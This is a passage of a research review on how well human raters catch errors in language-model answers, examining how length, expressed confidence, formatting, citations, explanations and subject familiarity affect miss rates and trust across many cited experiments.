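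Participants' confidence rose with each increase in certainty and length. The evidence was strong in every case, though weakest for the step from short to long explanations, where the data were 25 times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not (a Bayes factor of 25). The longer explanations did not help participants judge the answers. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, with moderate evidence that the two were the same. Hedges that carry no information have a similar effect.

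Raters were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the certainty expressed in the explanation matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. Compared with the default explanations, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2 and from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-4o. They chose the cut-offs for a match using the same responses, which probably exaggerates the gain somewhat. Across all the cut-offs they tried, AUROC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65.

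People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, apparently because they could suspect that the model was wrong without knowing the right answer. That suspicion may be enough for a rater who only has to flag errors.

The study measured confidence in an answer, so it provides no miss rate. Participants didn't look for errors within the explanations, and they were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions.

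The experiment also did not isolate word count. The nine-word version gave no reasons, and the models wrote each longer version from scratch. In one short, unsure explanation of a physics answer, GPT-3.5 ended by naming a different option as correct. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing reasons rather than from length. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF could reinforce the problem, since people tend to prefer longer explanations.

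### Planted errors in short, medium and long answers

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* did measure whether people reject wrong answers. Its 24 participants judged 15 answers that GPT-5 wrote in August 2025 to questions from a critical-thinking test, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Eight answers were right, and seven had a planted error. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length afterwards. The table shows the estimates from their statistical model and a sensitivity calculated from those estimates.

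| Length | Wrong answers rejected (95% interval) | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% | 0.3 |

Participants seemed to catch the most errors in medium-length answers, but the evidence is weak. The intervals are wide, and the medium-length interval overlaps the other two. With only seven wrong answers spread over three groups, one or two unusually easy questions could produce the peak. The statistical model gave each question its own baseline difficulty, but it can't reliably separate difficulty from length with so few questions in each group. It had no corresponding term for participants, so the intervals may be too narrow if some people are more sceptical than others.

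The planted errors also provide little evidence about partial checking. Each one was in the conclusion and contradicted the reasoning just before it, so a reader could find it by comparing the two, however long the answer was. Even the longest answer was only 150 words, which would take less than a minute to read.

Still, these participants rejected wrong answers least often when the answers were short, and they rejected short wrong answers no more often than short right ones. This may be because a short answer contains too little reasoning to expose a false conclusion. The results count against a simple rule that longer answers hide more errors.

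### Length as a sign of error

Long answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each statement independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 5 statements has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 has a 33% chance. Models may also write more when they are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones.

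*HalluCXR* (2026) reports that when models interpreted chest X-rays, outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. Length alone distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.78. Length did not help distinguish them on narrowly targeted questions (AUROC 0.45), where nearly all the replies were short.

A rater who becomes more confident as answers get longer may therefore be trusting the outputs that most need checking. These results show that length can help locate errors, but not that raters miss a larger share of the errors in long outputs, which also matters for predicting misses.

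### Checking one statement at a time

Raters who have to judge every statement separately can't skip any, and the developer rather than the rater decides how many false statements an answer may contain. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with whole-summary ratings on 120 long summaries. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 14.0 for whole summaries to 7.8 when annotators judged each clause. Some of that fall is probably arithmetical, since an average of many yes-or-no judgments tends to vary less than a single rating.

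In a separate test, freelancers judged 50 clauses with planted errors and 50 without, and got 93% right. Krishna and colleagues did not have people rate whole summaries containing the same errors, so the test doesn't show how many more errors people catch by judging clause by clause. They also scored each summary by the mean of its clause judgments, which gives 95 out of 100 to a summary with one false clause in 20. A developer who wants to catch isolated errors has to apply the strict rule to the clause judgments rather than average them.

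The main drawback is the time it takes. Annotators spent a median of 41 seconds per clause, but 116 seconds each on the first five, when they were still getting to know the source. At the overall median, 20 clauses take about 14 minutes and cost roughly $3.50 to $4.60 at the study's pay rate of $15 to $20 an hour. That is several times what the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment earned for a pair of outputs. Highlighting the source passages that seemed relevant to a clause saved no time overall and left accuracy at 92%.

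Krishna and colleagues also tried using a random half of the clause judgments. This ranked summaries in nearly the same order as the full set (Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it works for comparing systems. But checking half the clauses misses an isolated error at least half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not work well for summaries with very few errors.

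In some studies, finer labels took little or no extra time or money. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found that marking and explaining liked and disliked passages took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for simply choosing the better one. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports paying about $1.65 per example for either kind of label. However, CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators only had to mark what they had noticed while reading. They did not have to verify every statement, which is the slow part.

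Strict checking also produces more false alarms as answers get longer. If a rater wrongly flags 7% of true statements, an entirely correct answer with 20 statements has a 77% chance of receiving at least one flag. Someone would then have to review the flags.

Judging the parts of an answer separately can't help a rater who doesn't recognize a false statement. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers judge chatbot answers to medical questions section by section. They then sent 834 sections to medical experts, mostly because the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. In about 70% of comparisons on these sections, the expert found an error where the annotator had marked none. The reverse happened in about 3%.

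These sections were especially likely to contain errors, and the experts could revise their verdicts after reading comments about the alleged errors. Two experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, but this was barely better than chance because they called most sections wrong. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to suggest that many annotators read an error and did not mark it.

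## Formatting, fluency and technical language

Lists, headings and bold text may make an answer look more careful than it is, so that raters check less, or they may make it easier to see which claims need checking. Most studies of formatting can't settle this because they measure what people prefer, not whether they catch errors. No published experiment seems to have added headings, bullets or bold to otherwise identical text and counted the errors people then missed. The two closest experiments tested the layout of step-by-step reasoning, and their results conflict.

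### How Chatbot Arena estimates the effect of style

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into strength scores. The larger the gap between two models' scores, the more likely the stronger one is to win a vote. By itself, this method gives a model as much credit for winning votes with long answers as for winning them with correct ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) dealt with this by adding differences in style to the regression:

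P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's strength, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The four z terms compare the two answers' lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words) and their numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. Each z is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then normalized. Before normalization, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes.

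| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing here means scaling to standard deviations, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win just under 51%. The formatting coefficients are larger when length is left out, probably because long answers contain more formatting.

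Although these coefficients are small, controlling for style changed the rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 8th after LMSYS controlled for length alone, and to 11th after it controlled for formatting as well. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 15th and then 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th and then 10th. A slight advantage per vote can change a model's rank if the model formats nearly every answer heavily and its competitors have similar scores.

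LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of style control that adds the number of emojis and a five-level measure of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI also uses style control for its own leaderboard (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

None of these coefficients shows that voters missed errors. The votes record preferences and have no gold labels, so the regression can't separate voters who overlooked an error from those who noticed it and chose the answer anyway.

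The coefficients may not measure the effect of style. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational, and that writing out the reasoning for a problem could make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives a similar warning about positive sentiment. With gold labels, researchers could test whether an error loses an answer fewer votes when the answer is well formatted. They would still need to ask voters whether they noticed the error.

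Other comparisons of whole answers also don't show whether raters caught the errors, because someone choosing between two flawed answers may have noticed the flaws in both. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and concluded that the ratings were biased in how they treated factual errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which covers structure and jargon, also measures preferences rather than error detection.

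### Programmers and convincing wrong answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, recorded whether people recognized wrong answers. In the final version, published at the CHI conference in 2024, they put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found errors in 52% of the answers, but that rate is a poor guide to the models of late 2026 because GPT-3.5 is an early model.

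Twelve people, eleven of them students, had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each got through about five questions from a set of eight, and ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. They could search the web and run code, but could not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time and failed to recognize wrong answers 39.34% of the time. Neither percentage matches a whole number of the 56 pairs of ratings, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated them.

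Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong, compared with 63% of all ChatGPT answers in the set. The 77% figure alone therefore overstates how much the errors went with something participants found attractive.

When asked why they had missed errors, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Its polite, textbook-like language also came up in the interviews. Six participants mentioned their own lack of expertise. Misses had no significant relationship with how well people knew the topic, but with only 12 participants, the test could easily have missed one.

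People gave these explanations for their mistakes afterwards, and they may not have known what misled them. The researchers did not rewrite any wrong answers in clumsier prose to see whether people would then catch the errors. They also gave the human and ChatGPT answers the same fonts and code formatting, so the study can't measure the effect of visual layout.

A newer study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), found an even higher miss rate among programmers. It tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks some condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, so the outputs are much older than the study. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a miss rate of 51%. Their confidence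 was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Their sensitivity was about 0.6, which means they were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones, and their criterion was about 0.3, which means they were somewhat reluctant to call an assertion incorrect.

One example from the paper shows how plausible a wrong assertion can look. A function is supposed to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion is meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal numbers, so it fails on lists with duplicates. In a follow-up with ten developers, many compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. This kind of check can easily miss a condition that sounds right but does something slightly different.

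Some assertions came with a comment in English. Comments brought no overall improvement. Inaccurate comments reduced the odds of a correct verdict by 42% compared with accurate ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. A readable comment can therefore make programmers more confident without helping them. But the experiment does not directly test whether fluency hides errors, because it varied whether the comments were accurate, not how well they were written, and the 42% also covers verdicts on correct assertions.

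### Skimming and fluent prose

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, examined how evaluators reach their verdicts. Three evaluators scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat to 23 prompts over three rounds. Two analysts judged the same answers, then reviewed the evaluators' scores and comments. All five belonged to the research team, which works on communication technology at the University of Aveiro in Portugal.

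The analysts concluded that evaluators often skimmed for keywords. Evaluators tended to accept an answer as relevant if it named the right country or institution, even when it connected the facts wrongly. Fluent and dense answers got good scores despite contradictions or outdated information. One evaluator marked down a clear, complete answer for being too brief.

In the last round, some prompts asked about things that did not exist. Gemini correctly replied that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education was not real, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts considered this list speculative and misleading, but none of the evaluators had reported it.

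Evaluators also sometimes commented on depth or consistency when asked about correctness. In other studies too, a score labelled "accuracy" may partly reflect how thorough an answer seems.

The study is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for estimating how often fluency hides errors. The analysts inferred skimming from scores and comments and did not observe anyone reading. They had no fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer to compare, and the prompts and scoring forms changed between rounds, so changes in the task could explain any change in the evaluators' behaviour. Both evaluators and analysts described the workload as overwhelming, which could cause skimming however the answers were written. Many paid raters also work under pressure, though, so these conditions may be closer to ordinary rating than they seem.

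### Technical language

There is even less evidence about jargon. Some readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, saw technical depth as a barrier, while others counted it in the text's favour. In two experiments in *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. However, they deliberately did not control the complexity of the advice, and willingness to act on advice is different from missing an error in it.

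Hosking and colleagues varied the complexity of the wording and found no sign that complex wording hid factual errors. Raters may still miss more errors in text with jargon because jargon is common in subjects they don't know. In that case, simpler wording would not necessarily help them.

### Can structure make errors easier to find?

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that layout can affect how accurately people check a model's reasoning. They had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school mathematics problems, each student using one of four layouts. The layouts showed the same reasoning as ordinary paragraphs, highlighted steps, lines of simplified code or a diagram. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with paragraphs, 80.6% with highlighted steps, 82.5% with code and 85.6%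 with the diagram.

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The layouts might therefore have raised accuracy merely by making students more suspicious. That is less likely to explain the other main result, that students named the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time with paragraphs and 85.2% with the diagram. They were no slower with the diagram. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, step identification and time, which looks like a copying error, but the comparisons with paragraphs have their own figures.

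The new layouts also included a summary of the problem, colour-coded variables and, in most cases, buttons for moving through the steps. Any of these could have helped, so the result doesn't show what headings or bullets would do in an ordinary chatbot answer.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a less favourable result for structure. GPT-5 solved problems in six formats, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for errors and later chose their favourite format.

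| Format | Preferred overall | Faulty step identified | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plain steps with an agreement score from repeated attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

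Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but verify better with plain steps. The evidence for the preference is weaker than the evidence for better verification, because the plan format beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11.

Each person checked one solution per format, so the other percentages also rest on few judgments. The figures for finding the faulty step are consistent with 21 of 22 for plain steps and 12 of 21 for plans, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The false alarms are consistent with 2 and 5 out of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5 wrote the solutions for each format from a different prompt, so they differed in length, wording and detail as well as structure.

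The two experiments may be compatible. Lim and colleagues' "plain" format was already divided into steps, whereas Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues compared their layouts with paragraphs. Dividing reasoning into steps may help people check it, while a plan or template gives them something else to match against the solution. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

To isolate the effect of ordinary formatting, researchers would have to keep every sentence the same and change only the layout. Randomly assigned raters would see a mix of right and wrong answers, either as plain paragraphs or with headings, bullets and bold, and would mark any errors they found within a realistic time limit. If formatting only makes answers look reliable, raters should flag fewer answers, both right and wrong, which means a higher criterion with unchanged sensitivity. If it helps them check, their sensitivity should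 rise and they should find the false statement more often. Both effects could occur together and leave the miss rate unchanged, so the study would need to include right answers to detect them.

Testing the effect of bold text would require a separate comparison, with the false statement in bold in some versions and a true one in others, because emphasis could draw attention to the error or away from it. The experiment would also have to be much larger than Lim and colleagues' study, which had roughly 20 independent judgments of wrong answers per format. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 50% with 80% power takes nearly 400 such judgments per layout.

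## Citations, quotations and explanations

A citation supports a claim only if the source exists, covers the right subject and backs up the claim. In the answer, a rater sees only a number or a link. Hovering over it may show the web address, and opening it shows whether the page exists and roughly what it is about. The rater has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim, and even then the page could be wrong.

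Quotation marks suggest that the words come straight from a source, but a rater has to find the passage to confirm the wording and see whether the context changes its meaning. (Quotation marks also help predict which of two answers people choose, but that is a matter of preference.)

### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust answers more. In March 2024, 303 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations were either valid, taken from the top Google results for the text of the answer, or random, taken from other participants' questions.

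Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with one or five citations than with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and that random citations scored 0.27 points below valid ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points above no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the ratings varied so widely that a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

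The experiment counted a citation as checked when a participant hovered over it to see the address, and did not record whether anyone read the source. People checked citations on 10% of the answers that had them, and 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Those shown five citations were more likely to check (59 of 101) than those shown one (24 of 96). People put less trust in answers they checked, either because they already doubted those answers or because of what they saw when they checked.

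Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. People who noticed an irrelevant source seem to have ignored it rather than counted it against the answer. That was reasonable here, since the researchers had added the citations after GPT-4 wrote the answers, so a bad citation wasn't evidence about whether the answer was right. But participants' trust in later answers didn't fall either, so a rater who reacts this way to one bad citation may go on trusting the others.

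Checking can't explain most of the gap between valid and random citations. If people checked a tenth of the answers, their ratings of those answers would have had to drop by nearly 3 points to lower the overall average by 0.27. Some of the gap may come from differences between the 110 people who saw valid citations and the 87 who saw random ones. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more reliable than they are.

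In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries. References increased trust, with no gap between valid references and those that were broken, invalid or made up. This comparison was within participants, so differences between people can't explain the result. Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more, so clicking on a source is not always a sign of suspicion.

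Neither experiment compared people's verdicts with gold labels, so the extra trust may have been deserved and need not mean more missed errors.

### How often cited sources support the claim

Citations deserve more trust the more often their sources support the claims. Four audits used language models to judge this. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to public search and research tools. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write research reports. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers biomedical questions, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) covers chatbots that search the web.

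| Audit | Systems | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues | Five research tools and GPT-5 with web search, August 2025 | The cited page supports the statement | 31–79% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The cited page supports the facts in the sentence | 39–77% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 | The cited paper fully supports the claim | 37%, with another 47% partly supported |
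| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | Chatbots with web search | The citation right after the claim supports it | 30–46% |

A quick look would not reveal most of the problems. For the 11 closed models that Onweller and colleagues tested, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%. A report that draws on more research may therefore have less reliable citations, even though it probably looks more thorough.

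These percentages are rough. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counted uncertain cases as failures. Both choices lower the scores. The judge that Venkit and colleagues used agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks). Their paper also gives two figures for Gemini's research tool, 50.3% and 40.3%. Other tests have produced better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

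A claim can be true and well supported even when its citation is bad. In the chatbot audit, many claims had support from a source cited elsewhere in the response or from a search result the chatbot never cited. *OpenBioRQ* reports no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. A rater who rejected every answer with a bad citation would probably reject many correct answers.

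More recent models still overstate what their sources show. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models including GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, so earlier work had not answered them. In 43 cases, the models said that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, and they were wrong in 34 of them. The share of errors is high partly because the questions were new, which makes closely matching papers rare.

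When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On a larger set of questions that he made by altering published studies, models checking separately rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Models can therefore catch many citation errors that would take a rater a long time to find.

### Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

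The most direct evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each person saw both right and wrong answers from Theta, and the researchers varied whether these came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

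When answers included sources, people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

How much sources help probably depends on what they contain and whether people open them. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that participants were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information. A source that is only on topic might not help, and raters paid per item have little reason to open it. In the earlier experiment with hedged medical answers, people rarely clicked the source links.

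### When the explanation is convincing but wrong

A cited source can contradict a model's answer, but an explanation usually comes from the same model, so it may repeat the mistake and add reasons to believe it.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this with GPT-3.5. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia, aiming to fool readers. GPT-3.5 had access to relevant Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

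The d' and c values in the table come from the published averages. For these values, a rater who disagreed with GPT-3.5's verdict counts as having flagged it, even in the groups that did not see the verdict.

| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
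| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

People who saw a wrong explanation accepted the wrong verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Checking a claim took about one minute with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. Adding the explanation to the passages seemed to make people miss more errors, but with 16 people per group this could be chance.

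When participants explained their decisions, they often said that GPT-3.5's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Some of those quotations, or the reasoning around them, were wrong. Among people who rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the clues people used.

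### Explanations that people can't easily check

Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on problems that participants probably couldn't solve. High school graduates, about 25 per group, each judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 generated all the answers, and half were wrong. Participants earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

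One group saw only the answer. A second saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the remaining groups, another model wrote either an argument that the answer was right or arguments for and against it. As before, d' and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Shown with the answer | Miss rate | Right answers rejected | False trust | d' | c |
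|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 34.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their figures show the opposite. They attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to people being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without more information.

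They also conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But sensitivity was higher with every type of explanation than with none, and it was about the same for reasoning traces as for arguments on both sides. These two differed mainly in criterion, with people who saw both sides more willing to reject answers than people who saw reasoning traces.

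All these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even the largest difference in miss rate, between one-sided arguments and arguments on both sides, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. Those who did not find it helpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they understood the reasoning may have made people less careful, but participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

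### Arguments for and against as a remedy

In both experiments, people who saw arguments on both sides missed fewer errors than people who saw a one-sided explanation, but they also rejected more correct answers. In the study by Si and colleagues, sensitivity was almost identical (0.76 and 0.74) and nearly all of the change was in the criterion, so showing both sides mostly made people more sceptical.

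At the rates Si and colleagues found, showing both sides raises accuracy by 21 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 14 points when the model is right. It therefore increases the number of correct verdicts only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. With the figures from Palod and colleagues, the threshold is about 36%.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. At the rates Palod and colleagues report, people shown arguments on both sides instead of one-sided arguments would catch about 6 more errors and reject about 60 more right answers. That could still be worthwhile if a missed error does serious harm or if someone can easily review the rejected answers. Compared with showing only the answer, showing both sides reduced misses and false alarms by about 7 percentage points each, but neither reduction is statistically reliable.

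The method might work better if the arguments against wrong answers were more specific than those against right ones. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the answer to an integral was right, and the argument against it only listed mistakes that someone could have made. Si and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes supported the same verdict when arguing each side, and people mentioned such agreement in about 27% of the reasons they gave for their decisions.

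### Persuasive explanations that don't improve decisions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect on accuracy. The study's 320 participants predicted whether students had passed a class or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and GPT-4o's prediction. For each task, three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

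Explanations did not significantly change accuracy and had no clear effect on calibration, meaning how closely people's confidence tracked whether they were right. People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from people following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but people took longer to decide when they saw them.

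This task differs from looking for an error in an answer, because a prediction can be wrong even if every statement in the explanation is true and the reasoning is sensible. A student with good study habits may still fail, and careful reading of the explanation would not expose the error. Unlike most raters, participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. They could have missed more errors even though there was no effect on overall accuracy, because following the model more often also means accepting more of its correct predictions.

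*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations raised confidence without improving decisions, but the judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and in one test they estimated how far off each forecast was. Their accuracy was 45% without an explanation, 48% with the right explanation and 46% with one written for a different week. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. The right explanation raised confidence significantly, and the mismatched one fell just short of significance. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so the judges may have been responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

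In another test, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked the judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts without explanations and 15% with them, which Lukassen and colleagues describe as false reassurance. With explanations, the judges also wrongly flagged fewer ordinary forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.1 while the criterion rose from 1.1 to 1.6, so the explanations made the judges more reluctant to flag forecasts but no worse at telling corrupted forecasts from ordinary ones. Since the judges were also the models that wrote the explanations, this result is more relevant to automated checking than to human raters.

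## Unfamiliar subjects and kinds of error

Explanations are hardest to check for raters who don't know the subject. Unlike length or tone, a subject's unfamiliarity depends on the rater as well as the output. A solicitor can easily follow an answer about contract law that is opaque to a nurse. A developer who wants to use the subject to predict which errors raters will miss therefore needs to know something about the raters. The developer may not need to know much, because a language model can often identify questions whose answers few people could check, such as those about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

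Unfamiliarity with a subject could make raters miss more errors in two ways. A rater who has never learned the rules on hearsay can't notice that an answer misapplies them. The same rater may also rely more on confident wording, length or citations, because they have little else to judge by. Adding these features to a wrong answer would sway non-specialists more than specialists if the second effect exists, but not if only the first does.

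To separate the two, researchers could show specialists and non-specialists the same right and wrong answers in plain and polished versions. They would have to compare shifts in criterion rather than changes in percentage points, because the same shift that lowers detection from 70% to 60% among specialists would lower it only from 10% to 6% among people who rarely spot errors.

Three recent sets of experiments come close to this design. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people questions on subjects they didn't know, but varied no surface feature. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, and Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, varied the label for who had produced the material, on tasks that required no specialist knowledge. The label experiments can show whether people rely on a cue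 when they have the knowledge they need, but not whether they would rely on it more without that knowledge.

### Questioning a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and answered again. They spent a median of seven minutes per question and could not consult other sources. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions, but told people only that it was right most of the time.

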